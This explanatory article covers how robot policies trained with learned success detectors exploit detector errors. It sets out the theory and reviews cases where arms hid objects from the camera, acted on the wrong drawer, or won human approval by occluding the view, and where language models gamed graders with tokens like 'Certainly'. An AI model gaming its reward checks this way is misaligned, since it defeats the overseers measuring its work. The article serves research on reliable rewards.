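# Robot policies that exploit errors in learned success detectors

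## Rewarding a robot with a learned success detector

A success detector is a model that uses camera images to score whether a robot has completed its task. Engineers use it to grade each attempt in reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trial and error. Because the detector is a neural network trained on a limited set of examples, it makes mistakes, and robots trained this way tend to learn behavior that exploits them. The robot settles into an arrangement of arm and objects that the detector scores as success although the task is not done. Researchers had described this problem by 2018, and it persists in 2026 with the large vision-language models that some laboratories use as detectors.

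### A mug, a coaster and a camera

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, trained a seven-jointed Sawyer arm to push a mug onto a coaster. The mug's starting position varied between trials, and a trial succeeded only if the mug ended up completely within the coaster.

At each step the learning system received one 84×84-pixel colour image, with no joint angles or coordinates for the mug. That image is the *state*, s. (Strictly, it is an observation of the state, but most authors in this area ignore the difference.) The *action*, a, is a desired motion of the gripper. The *policy*, π(a|s), is the learned rule the robot uses to choose actions, here a small neural network that turns each image into a probability distribution over motions. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from start to stop.

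The *reward*, r(s, a), is a number attached to each step. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make the expected total as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards worth less. The reward r is the algorithm's only source of information about what people want from the robot. If r is high when the arm hovers over an empty coaster, hovering is a valid solution to the equation.

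### Why engineers learn the reward

With the right coordinates the reward is easy to write. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, give one for a simulated arm that pushes a cylinder to a goal position:

r = −0.2 · ‖x_block − x_arm‖ − ‖x_block − x_goal‖

The first term rewards the robot for moving its arm towards the block, and the second for moving the block towards the goal. The program can read x_block directly in a simulator, but on a real table somebody has to measure it. Singh and colleagues list the instruments that earlier projects installed for such measurements: thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture or purpose-built vision systems to track objects, and accelerometers to detect the state of a door. A new task usually requires new instruments, and the robot receives no reward outside the room where they are installed.

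Some tasks can be rewarded with a hand-written rule instead. If the gripper holds a part rigidly, the part's position can be calculated from the arm's own sensors. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training real robots, used a hand-specified reward of this kind for inserting a circuit board. Better image segmentation has also made hand-written rules practical for more tasks. *BEE* (2026) rewards a cloth-aligning robot by outlining the cloth and its target region in the camera image and measuring how much the two outlined areas overlap. A trial succeeds when the overlap divided by the total area they cover exceeds 0.85.

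For many other tasks, people can tell at a glance whether an image shows success but would struggle to write a program that does the same. The mug task took about 6,200 steps in about 90 minutes, so a person grading every image would have had to judge more than one a second. It is more practical to label a few images and train a model to grade the rest.

### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a **binary classifier**. A person supplies images labelled success or failure, and a network learns to predict the label before reinforcement learning begins. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe a typical recipe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, as part of a system they call HIL-SERL. An operator steers the arm through the task and collects about 200 success images and 1,000 failure images in about five minutes. The classifier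 generally exceeds 95% accuracy on evaluation data. For the mug, the failure images would show the mug beside the coaster, the mug half over its edge, the arm nowhere near either, and any other failures the operator thinks of.

To train a **discriminator**, the operator supplies only success examples (Singh and colleagues used 80 images for the mug). The network learns to tell these examples from the states the current policy reaches, which serve as the failures, and its training alternates with the policy's. VICE, the algorithm that Fu and colleagues introduced, works this way. The score therefore measures how much an image resembles the success examples as opposed to the robot's current behaviour, and it shifts as that behaviour changes.

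A **general vision-language reward model** takes a video and a written instruction, such as "push the mug onto the coaster", and returns a score, so one network can serve any task that can be put into words. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes one built on a four-billion-parameter vision-language model and trained on more than a million trajectories from 21 robot platforms, including failed attempts. Hugging Face's *TOPReward* documentation describes a method that needs no robot training. It feeds the video to an off-the-shelf vision-language model and reads out the log-likelihood that the instruction is true. These models can be used without photographing the mug, but the instruction must then specify everything the photographs would have shown, and nobody has tested the model on that particular mug and camera.

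### From score to reward

Suppose the detector outputs p, the probability that the current image shows a finished task. Fu and colleagues use its logarithm:

r(s) = log p(e = 1 | s)

where e = 1 stands for the event "the task is done". As the mug approaches the coaster, p might go from 0.02 to 0.6 to 0.95, and the reward from −3.9 to −0.5 to −0.05. The logarithm has a justification beyond convenience. A sum of log-probabilities is the log of a product, so a policy that maximizes the total reward maximizes, roughly, the probability that the event holds at every step of the episode. Fu and colleagues also derive a different objective for the case where the event need only happen once, and the choice makes a difference. In a simulated running task with hand-set probabilities, both objectives left the runner about equally far from its target on average (1.33 and 1.35), but the "at least once"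 version came much closer at its best moment, 0.97 against 2.01. The practical attraction of log-probabilities is that they often rise smoothly as the robot nears the goal, which gives the learning algorithm something to climb.

Many real-robot systems discard that slope and use a **thresholded reward**, which is 1 if p exceeds a cut-off and 0 otherwise. *PAKT* (2026) sets the cut-off at 0.85 for four assembly tasks. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a vision-language model asked for a plain yes or no accepted too many failed attempts when labelling robot videos. Accepting a video only when the model's probability for "yes" exceeded 0.8 substantially reduced these errors. A stricter cut-off can also reject successful attempts.

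A **progress score** estimates how much of a task is complete, from 0 to 1. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues train a network to predict it from expert demonstrations by giving frame t of a T-frame video the target t/T, so the halfway frame is labeled 0.5. The same network has a separate output for success, and Hugging Face's *ROBOMETER* documentation lets the user choose either the latest frame's progress or a success value thresholded to 0 or 1 as the reward. Progress is harder to estimate than success. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same image can represent different amounts of progress depending on the task and on what happened earlier. Training on elapsed time carries a further risk, because elapsed time tracks achievement in a good demonstration but not in a bad attempt. For example, an arm may sweep across the table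 as if pushing a mug but miss it, so that time passes without the mug moving.

The detector's output often also determines when the attempt ends. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), an automatic detector gives a reward of 1 on the step at which it detects success, and the episode ends there. RLinf's *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)* documentation describes a setting in which a reward model's output also triggers the reset for the next attempt. A false success therefore gives the wrong reward and also ends the episode before the mug could have reached the coaster. Discounting makes this worse when the robot can reach the wrongly scored state sooner than the goal. If the arm can reach that state in 30 steps and the coaster in 100, then with γ = 0.99 the false success is worth 0.74 at the start of the episode and the real one 0.37.

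### False positives and false negatives

For a detector with a yes-or-no output there are four possible cases:

| | Detector outputs "success" | Detector outputs "not done" |
|---|---|---|
| **Mug completely within the coaster** | True positive: the robot earns reward for doing the task | False negative: the robot does the task and earns nothing |
| **Mug anywhere else** | False positive: the robot earns reward for a failure | True negative: the robot fails and earns nothing |

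*True success* here means task completion measured independently of the detector, by a person, extra sensors or the internal state of a simulator. A *false positive state* is one that the detector scores as success although the task is not done.

*RoboReward* (2026) gives a real-robot example of each error by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a 2025 Google model designed for robotics. In one video, the robot pulled a drawer open, but the model graded the attempt 2 out of 5. This is a false negative, which weakens the learning signal. In another, the model gave 5 out of 5 while the robot was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it should have placed it. A false positive like this reinforces the wrong behaviour.

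Accuracy does not show which kind of error a detector makes. On a test set with 200 successes and 1,000 failures, a detector that labeled every attempt a failure would be 83% accurate but useless. A detector that accepted 50 of the failures and made no other errors would be about 96% accurate, but those 50 might all be the same kind of failure, one the arm could easily repeat.

### The exploitation problem

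Fu and colleagues raised this problem in 2018 when explaining why they did not simply train a classifier and use it as the reward. They wrote that it was unclear how to choose the failure examples, and that "an RL agent can learn to exploit the classifier", just as it can exploit a hand-written reward. Singh and colleagues explained a year later how this happens. The policy reaches states unlike those in the classifier's training data, and the classifier wrongly labels them as successes. How serious the problem is depends on the failure examples, and they considered full protection possible within the standard method only if those examples covered the entire state space. For the mug, that would mean photographing every position of mug and arm that the robot could bring about, under every possible lighting condition, which is impractical.

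*Exploitation* means that training moves the policy towards false positive states because they earn reward. It doesn't require cunning on the policy's part. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) shows a robot that should push an object onto a marker but instead holds its arm in a peculiar pose, which the classifier gives a success probability of 1.0. The optimizer had found a state with high reward, and none of the classifier's training images labeled this pose as a failure.

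A badly described goal can produce behaviour that looks much the same. Fu and colleagues repeat a textbook example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns reward for picking up dirt, so it dumps the dirt out and picks it up again. Singh and colleagues produced a milder case on a real arm that had to drape a cloth over a box. For comparison, they tried a hand-written reward based on the distance from the gripper to a goal position. The gripper went straight to that position, but the cloth did not end up draped over the box. Both rewards were measured correctly, but the people who wrote them had specified the wrong goal. In the mug task, the goal is specified correctly, but the detector misjudges whether the robot has achieved it.

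A practical way to tell whether the goal or the detector is at fault is to show the final state to the person who set the task and ask whether it meets the goal as they stated it. If it does, the goal needs rewriting; otherwise, the detector needs correcting. The distinction is less clear when example images are the only statement of the goal. If an operator had carelessly included images of the mug hanging over the coaster's edge among the successes, a policy that left it there would be meeting the goal as stated.

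### Detectors in use in 2026

Real-robot reinforcement learning still uses small classifiers trained for a single task. PAKT trains one for each of its four tasks, on top of a frozen, pretrained image network, because success looks so different between tasks. *WoVR+* (2026), which trains policies inside a learned simulator, also uses one small image classifier per task or task stage. It labels every frame from the first annotated success onward as positive and all other frames as negative, and keeps the classifier fixed while the policy learns. Hand-written rules also remain in use, as in BEE.

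Most new research focuses on vision-language models. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods built on these or related models and sorts them by what each one estimates: whether the task is done, how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, what return or remaining time to expect, or a mixture of these. The methods appeal partly because they save labour. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), a learned success reward replaced the person who had pressed a key to mark each success on three tasks with a real arm. Retrained discriminators are less prominent, though SERL offers VICE as an option.

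Policies still exploit the newer models. *SOLE-R1* (2026) finds that general-purpose vision-language models used as rewards fail mainly through such exploitation, with high scores but low true success. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), frequent false positives from an unadapted model left a real robot with a much weaker policy. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The strongest ranked finished attempts well enough to select or filter them, but none met the survey's requirements for a step-by-step reward. A policy trains directly against such a reward, and the survey argues that this use requires the detector to be most faithful to the task.

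## How training turns detector errors into behaviour

A detector with 95% accuracy on a test set can still fail as a reward, because the images it scores during training come from the robot's own behaviour instead of the test set. Each update shifts that behaviour towards whatever raises the detector's score.

### Why test accuracy does not carry over

Accuracy is an average over a particular collection of images. Write d(s) for the share of images that show state s, and err(s) for the detector's mistake there, 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

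error rate = Σₛ d(s) · err(s)

The operator fixes d for the test set by choosing the photographs, but during training the policy determines d and changes it as it learns. Suppose the detector wrongly accepts one pose, with the arm hovering over an empty coaster, and one test image in a thousand shows that pose. The mistake lowers test accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. If the robot later ends every attempt in that pose, the same detector is wrong about every attempt.

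Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found a gap of this kind in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to score how well a software agent's recent behaviour matched an instruction. On test data, 98% of the matches it accepted were genuine, yet agents trained with its rewards scored 10.8, compared with 16.8 for agents trained without them. The detector probably accounts for only part of that loss, because the fixed list of instructions suited the game badly and didn't cover how to respond to zombie attacks. Language-model training shows a similar drift. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of automatic graders and describe a grader that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

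A detector can also give high scores to states missing from its training data, because a neural network returns a score for any image and nothing in training forces the scores for unfamiliar ones to be low. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, showed this in a small simulated world of two rooms, where the true reward was for staying in the inner one. They trained reward networks on comparisons between clips of behaviour. The policy that gathered the clips mostly stayed in the inner room, so the outer room was nearly absent from the data, and the networks gave some states there high scores by accident. When the researchers froze each network and solved for a new policy from scratch, some of the new policies did better than the one that had gathered the data, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to zero true reward.

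Good behaviour in the data can make this problem worse. In a second experiment, on a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues gave the data-gathering policy more practice between rounds of labelling. It ran better, but new policies trained on the finished reward ran worse. They suspect that the clips ended up with too little poor running for the network to learn how to score it. This reward was learned from comparisons rather than success labels, but a success classifier's scores are just as unconstrained on behaviour its examples don't cover.

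A detector error does no harm if the robot never visits the state where it occurs, but reinforcement learning makes a visit likely. Early in training, the robot acts partly at random and occasionally reaches a state that the detector wrongly accepts as a success. The algorithm raises the probability of the actions that led there, so the robot returns and collects the reward more often, which raises the probability again.

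High test accuracy does little to prevent this, because accuracy reflects the detector's average error, while training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest. As a rough calculation, suppose there are a thousand distinct kinds of failure, and the detector has an independent 0.5% chance of accepting each. On a test set that samples them evenly, it will score about 99.5% accuracy on failures. Yet it will accept five kinds on average, and the chance that it accepts at least one is over 99%. One is enough for the policy to exploit, provided the arm can reach it more easily than the goal.

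### The exponential tilt

A formula relates how far a policy moves towards false positive states to how often it reached them before training, how highly the detector scores them, and how strongly training optimizes for that score.

Let τ stand for a whole attempt, p₀(τ) for the probability that the starting policy produces it, and r(τ) for the total reward the detector gives it. Suppose that training chooses new probabilities p(τ) to maximize expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

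Σ p(τ) r(τ) − β · Σ p(τ) log( p(τ) / p₀(τ) )

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies behave identically and grows as they diverge. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. A larger β means weaker optimization, so 1/β measures the strength of optimization.

To find the best p, differentiate with respect to each p(τ), using a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1:

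r(τ) − β log( p(τ) / p₀(τ) ) − β − λ = 0

Solving for p(τ) gives

p(τ) = p₀(τ) · exp( r(τ)/β ) / M

where M is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's attempts. This is the *exponential tilt*. Training keeps the starting policy's attempts and reweights each one by the exponential of its reward.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, use the tilt to explain which failures grow when a robot policy trains against a visual reward model. They sort attempts into outcomes, such as success, wrong-object failure (the right action on the wrong object) and other failure. Adding up the formula over all attempts that end in outcome c gives

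p(c) = p₀(c) · M_c / M

where M_c is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting attempts with that outcome.

Under weak optimization this simplifies. When r/β is small, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. With r̄_c for the outcome's mean reward and r̄ for the mean over all attempts,

p(c) / p₀(c) ≈ 1 + (r̄_c − r̄) / β

An outcome therefore becomes more frequent when its mean reward exceeds the overall average, whether or not it is a success. A failure can meet this condition even if it scores lower than a success. If most early attempts accomplish nothing and score near zero, for example, a failure with a middling score is above average.

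The average must cover only attempts that the policy can substitute for one another. In one of Luo and colleagues' tasks, the robot stacks a cube, and the starting policy picks the cube by its position. When the robot stacks the wrong cube, it does so instead of stacking the right one, so wrong stacks should be compared with correct stacks rather than with all attempts.

The tilt is also limited as a model of training because it only reweights what the starting policy already does, so a behaviour with zero probability stays at zero. Real training also produces new behaviour, and Luo and colleagues treat the formula as a first-order description when training adjusts the whole network.

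### Two worked examples

Both examples treat the reward as constant within each outcome, so that M_c is just exp(r/β).

The inputs to the first come from Luo and colleagues' drawer task, in which a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer and sometimes opens the upper one instead. The reward model is ROBOMETER. Their starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The mean rewards were 0.64 for success, 0.61 for the wrong drawer and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. At 1/β = 2:

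| Outcome | Starting share | Reward r | exp(2r) | Share × exp(2r) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 2.081. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both rise, while the share of low-scoring failures falls. The measured training runs changed in the same direction. An engineer who watched only the success rate would see it rise from 17% to 30% and have no reason to worry.

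Stronger optimization does not quickly fix this. With these rewards, the wrong-object share keeps growing until 1/β is about 9, where it peaks at 37%. Past that point, the average reward exceeds the 0.61 that wrong-object failures receive, so their share begins to shrink, but only slowly because success scores just 0.03 higher.

In the second example the false positive is rare but scores slightly higher than success. The numbers are invented:

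| Outcome | Starting share | Reward | Share at 1/β = 10 | Share at 1/β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1% | 0.9 | 78% | 6% |
| False positive | 0.1% | 1.0 | 21% | 94% |
| Other failure | 98.9% | 0 | 1% | about 0% |
| *Average reward* | | *0.01* | *0.91* | *0.99* |

With a cut-off of 0.5, this detector would correctly classify about 99.9% of the starting policy's attempts. Training first raises the success rate from 1% to a peak of about 78% near 1/β = 9. Successes and false positives are equally common at about 1/β = 23, and by 1/β = 50 nearly every attempt is a false positive. The average reward never falls throughout. A penalty that held training near the peak would preserve most of the benefit, but the detector's score doesn't show where the peak is.

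In practice, rewards vary among attempts with the same outcome, and at high 1/β this variation strongly affects how much the policy favours that outcome. Suppose half the attempts with some outcome earn 0 and half earn 1. Their mean reward is 0.5, but at 1/β = 10 the average of exp(r/β) is about 11,000, the same as for a constant reward of 0.93. Under strong optimization, an outcome's highest-scoring attempts therefore matter more than its mean. A kind of failure that usually scores badly can still dominate if a few versions of it get top scores.

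### Low training error and high regret

*Regret* is the gap in true performance between the best available policy and the one that training produces. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that regret can be high even when the reward model's error in training was small. Luo and colleagues cite this paper to support the point that a reward model can predict well and still lead to a poor policy after optimization.

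The second worked example shows that a detector's average error can be small while the regret of the policy trained on it is large. The true reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Over the starting policy's attempts, the detector's average error is 0.01 × 0.1 for the successes it scores at 0.9, plus 0.001 × 1 for the false positives, which totals 0.002. After strong optimization, the policy succeeds 6% of the time, so its regret is 0.94 if some policy could succeed every time.

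If the starting policy reached the false positive a hundred times less often, in 0.001% of attempts, few test sets would contain one. False positives would still overtake success at about 1/β = 69, instead of 23. The detector could withstand only three times as much optimization because the starting frequency enters the formula as a multiplier, while the reward enters through an exponential.

If the detector's score never differed from the true reward by more than ε on any possible attempt, the policy with the highest detected reward could fall short of the best policy by at most 2ε, because the detector might overrate the chosen policy by ε and underrate the best one by ε. But test sets estimate the average error over the attempts they sample, which doesn't limit the error on other attempts.

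### Do false positives hurt more than false negatives?

The tilt is a reason to expect that they do, at least when the detector repeats its errors. Suppose the detector always gives 0 instead of 1 to half of the starting policy's successes. The other half keep their full weight, so the total weight of successes falls by at most half. If the detector instead gives 1 to a failure, that failure's weight is multiplied by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 when 1/β = 10.

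Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) argue in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* that a robot that goes unrewarded for some successes can still learn from the others, but that rewarding a failure encourages the robot to repeat it. They tested this on a simulated arm that had to move its gripper to a target position. They randomly changed failure rewards to success rewards in one set of runs and did the reverse in another. The arm learned the task even at a very high false negative rate, but its performance dropped sharply as the false positive rate rose. The paper gives these results only as curves, from two random seeds.

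Equal false positive and false negative rates can produce very different numbers of errors, though. If the arm is on target in one step out of a hundred, a 10% false positive rate produces about ten false rewards for every true one, while a 10% false negative rate removes one true reward in ten. Some of the difference that Lin and colleagues saw may come from this imbalance, which is typical of robot tasks early in training.

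They also built a reward with no false positives. It gave a reward only when the camera image matched the goal image exactly, which almost never happens, so nearly every success was a false negative. To obtain any reward, they relabelled stored attempts, treating the image the robot had reached as its goal. With two further adjustments to rebalance the rewards and discard likely false negatives, a simulated arm learned to push a rope into shape nearly as well as one that received rewards based on the simulator's own state. Without those adjustments, a real arm on a reaching task did much worse and its training eventually diverged.

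Huang and colleagues tested errors tied to particular places in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to collect a key and then leave through a door, and a list of instructions described the route. The researchers read the agent's position from the game engine and used it to simulate reward models with chosen faults. Every agent in the table also received a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

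| Instruction reward added to the curiosity bonus | Runs that reached the exit | Learning score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0.608 |
| Also pays a little for coming near a target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Pays for later steps before earlier ones are done | 16.7% | 0.051 |

The agents in the last row followed the final instruction and kept walking towards the door without the key that opens it. Those in the row above sometimes earned reward for falling off a cliff near a target. Huang and colleagues treat the agent with no instruction reward as a case of complete false negatives, and by that comparison false positives were far worse. But the comparison understates the harm of false negatives, because the curiosity bonus was enough to solve the game without any instructions. Every run with neither the bonus nor instructions failed. A robot whose only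 reward comes from its success detector would likewise receive no reward if the detector rejected everything.

Huang and colleagues avoided this extreme in a separate test. They either removed a percentage of the rewarded locations or added small one-off rewards of 0.1 across the same percentage of the map. The added rewards did more damage.

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied a success check that no policy learns from. In its simulated two-armed robot, a vision-language model breaks a task into short commands, a second model carries each one out, and the check determines when the next is issued. The researchers corrupted the check at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. At 10%, neither false positives nor false negatives did any harm. At the higher rates, false negatives reduced task success moderately, and false positives reduced it drastically,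 probably because the vision-language model moved on from unfinished commands.

Hu and colleagues point out that their detector errors were independent from one moment to the next, which makes false negatives look less harmful than they would be with a real detector. With a 50% error rate, the chance of missing a finished command five times in a row is only 3%, so the robot soon gets another chance to move on. A real detector that fails to recognize a finished state will probably fail again a moment later, because the image has barely changed, and the robot may be stuck on the command for a long time.

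### Random errors and repeatable ones

The same distinction matters even more when a policy trains on the detector. Let ρ₊ be the false positive rate, ρ₋ the false negative rate, and r* the true reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure. If errors strike at random, regardless of what the robot did, then, as Gupta and Joshi set out, the expected reward is

ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) · r*

The first term is the same for every outcome, so it cancels out of the tilt, leaving the true reward multiplied by J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. If both error rates are 20%, J is 0.6, and training at 1/β = 10 has the same effect as training on a perfect detector at 1/β = 6. Random errors weaken the signal, but they do not change which outcome has the higher expected reward as long as J is positive.

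The formula treats the two error rates alike, and experiments with language models roughly support this. Gupta and Joshi report a code-generation study by Rad and colleagues in which J was 0.3 throughout. The final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, against 20.8 with no errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied both rates between 5% and 50% and found that swapping them made little difference. For example, the best score was 0.878 with 50% false positives and 5% false negatives, and 0.896 with the rates swapped. With rates of 50% and 15%, however, the runs with more false negatives scored lower. Each setting had essentially one run, and the paper concludes that its results don't show either kind of error to be generally worse.

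Repeatable errors affect training differently. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models on long decimal sums and added errors to an otherwise perfect grader. Random errors mostly delayed learning. A grader that rejected every correct answer written in English also mostly delayed learning, even though it rejected nearly every answer at first, and one model learned to answer in Chinese.

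When a grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation Python code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with the correct grader. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound arithmetic, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the rewarded behaviour tends to accompany correct answers. Once nearly every answer earns full reward, the model has little left to learn from, but it unlearns the task only if the rewarded habit interferes with it.

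The errors of robot success detectors are mostly repeatable. A frozen network gives the same image the same score every time, and usually gives a nearly identical image a similar one, so a robot that finds a false positive state can return to it and collect the reward again. By analogy with the arithmetic results, a detector that accepts a mug half on the coaster might teach the robot to do the task sloppily, since the robot still has to push the mug there. A detector that accepts a hovering arm could teach the robot to leave the mug alone.

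Reducing the number of such errors does not always help. In another of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the grader accepted wrong answers within a fixed margin above or below the correct one, and learning stalled. When they removed one side of that margin, the grader made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because the remaining errors all pushed them in the same direction.

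## Recorded cases of robots exploiting their detectors

To show that a robot has exploited its detector, a researcher needs the detector's score and the true success rate for the same policy. Comparing that policy with its version before training, or with a policy trained on the true reward, also helps. Without such a comparison, the researcher can't tell whether a robot that ends up in wrongly scored states is exploiting the detector or is just bad at the task. Few published cases include the score, the success rate and a comparison.

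Most cases come from simulators, where measuring true success takes no extra work. Only three studies used real robots. Liang and colleagues trained policies directly on a robot arm, Luo and colleagues trained theirs in simulation and then ran them on an arm, and *SOLE-R1* used a real robot for six of its 40 tasks.

### Evidence hidden from the camera

An image-based detector can only judge what the camera shows, and the robot can change that by moving. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) reports two simulated arms that benefited from this. One had to lift a banana-shaped object out of a tray, and the other had to stack a red cube on a blue one. In the paper's third task, a two-legged figure had to walk forward.

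For each task they trained a network to predict the simulator's own reward from images, so its output was a graded score instead of a yes-or-no label. The training data consisted of 50 labelled attempts for walking and for lifting, and 200 for stacking. These came from a policy at different stages of learning, from random movement to competence, and therefore included failures. Xu and Denil then trained new policies on the network's predictions:

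- **Lifting:** The arm moved its gripper out of the camera's view and dropped the object. The network kept predicting a high reward.
- **Stacking:** The arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects, and the predicted reward was again high.
- **Walking:** The figure held a walking pose without moving forward, and the network rewarded it as if it were walking.

The failures in the training data probably didn't help because few of the images would have shown the object out of sight. They came from a policy that was learning from the true reward, which gives no credit for hiding an object. In the walking case, nothing blocked the view, but a still image of a body in mid-stride looks the same whether or not the body is moving.

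The policies also had information that the reward network lacked. Xu and Denil gave them the simulator's coordinates instead of images, to keep the focus on reward learning. The policies could therefore track an object that had disappeared from the camera image. Such behaviour might be harder to learn for a policy given only the same images as its detector, but the experiments don't test this.

Xu and Denil illustrate the three behaviours with selected frames and don't report how often each occurred, but their learning curves, averaged over five runs, show that the problem went beyond a few isolated attempts. On the walking task, true performance levelled off soon after training began, and on the lifting task the network substantially overestimated the reward. In the illustrated cases, a second network that cancelled the reward in unfamiliar states gave the correct low score.

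Newer models make similar mistakes. According to *SOLE-R1*, general-purpose vision-language models sometimes treated a blocked view of an object as evidence that the robot had lifted it, and policies learned to position the camera or the objects so that the model reported success. Human evaluators were also fooled in a 2017 OpenAI experiment, where a simulated arm won their approval by placing its hand between the camera and an object it had not grasped.

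### The right action on the wrong object

In a wrong-object failure, the detector recognizes the action but does not check whether the robot performed it on the object named in the instruction. This can happen even when the camera shows everything needed to catch the error.

Liang and colleagues recorded such failures while a policy learned on a real Franka arm. The arm had to move a bowl from a tall dish rack to a cluttered table. They started with π0, a pretrained robot policy that succeeded in 20% of trials. They left π0 unchanged and trained a smaller network to steer it by choosing the noise from which it generates its motions. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes.

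They compared two detectors. RoboReward grades an attempt from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as success. With ROBOMETER, their own model, an attempt counted as a success when the model's predicted probability of success exceeded 0.6. In both cases, a declared success ended the attempt.

| Detector | True successes accepted during training | Failures accepted during training | True success rate after training |
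|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 | 55% |
| ROBOMETER | 18 | 0 | 85% |

Almost nine in ten of RoboReward's success detections were false. It often gave the top grade when the arm handled an object other than the bowl.

The reward formula increased the incentive to exploit these errors. Each step subtracted one point from the robot's reward, partly offset by the detector's score of between 0 and 1. This penalty did not apply on the step when the detector registered success, so only a registered success could earn a positive reward. It also stopped the penalties from accumulating. A robot that quickly grabbed the wrong object could therefore earn more than one that was still working the bowl free.

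Even so, the policy trained with RoboReward improved from 20% to 55%. The false positives seem to have slowed learning without preventing it. Each final rate comes from 20 trials, so the gap between the detectors is only six trials, too small to measure the harm precisely. The error counts are totals for the whole run, so they don't show whether false positives became more common as the policy learned, which would be the clearest sign of exploitation. Liang and colleagues do not explain how they determined the true outcomes.

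**Simulated drawer task.** ROBOMETER had a clean record on the bowl task but not on the simulated drawer task of Luo and colleagues. In that task, the robot should open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. On a set of recorded attempts, ROBOMETER's success test, with the same 0.6 cut-off, accepted 73% of the successes and 89% of the wrong-drawer failures.

Luo and colleagues then trained policies using ROBOMETER's success probability at the end of each attempt as the reward. Each run consisted of 5,040 attempts. They measured outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer was at least 54 mm open. It was a wrong-object failure if the robot missed this target but opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. As a control, they trained the same starting policy in the same way, but the reward was the simulator's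 measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened.

| Reward used in training | Runs | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOMETER | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward (8-billion-parameter version) | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| ROBOMETER, with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

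The control makes this case convincing. The robot, task and learning algorithm were the same in every run, so the reward must account for the extra wrong-object failures. Training with ROBOMETER as the reward produced 9.2 percentage points more of these failures than rewarding true completion, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 13. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 9.2 points in every ROBOMETER run and by at most 4.1 points in any control run. Three more runs with each reward on a second machine gave similar results.

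A second experiment shows where the new failures came from. Luo and colleagues started from a different policy and drawer layout, and compared the same 2,560 test attempts before and after training on ROBOMETER. Of the attempts that had opened neither drawer far enough to count before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 attempts changed from success to wrong-object failure, and 50 changed the other way. Training had mostly taught the robot to open a drawer, but not to reliably choose the right one.

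The detector, ROBOMETER, seems to have had the same flaw: it could identify the task as opening a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction meant. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, ROBOMETER still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

Luo and colleagues built a physical copy of the cabinet and ran the trained policies on a Franka Research 3 arm without further training. They tested three policies per reward 40 times each, and the starting policy 120 times. On the real cabinet, success meant opening the middle drawer by at least 6 cm. A wrong-object failure meant pulling the upper drawer more than 2 cm past its starting position without completing the task.

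| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on ROBOMETER | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

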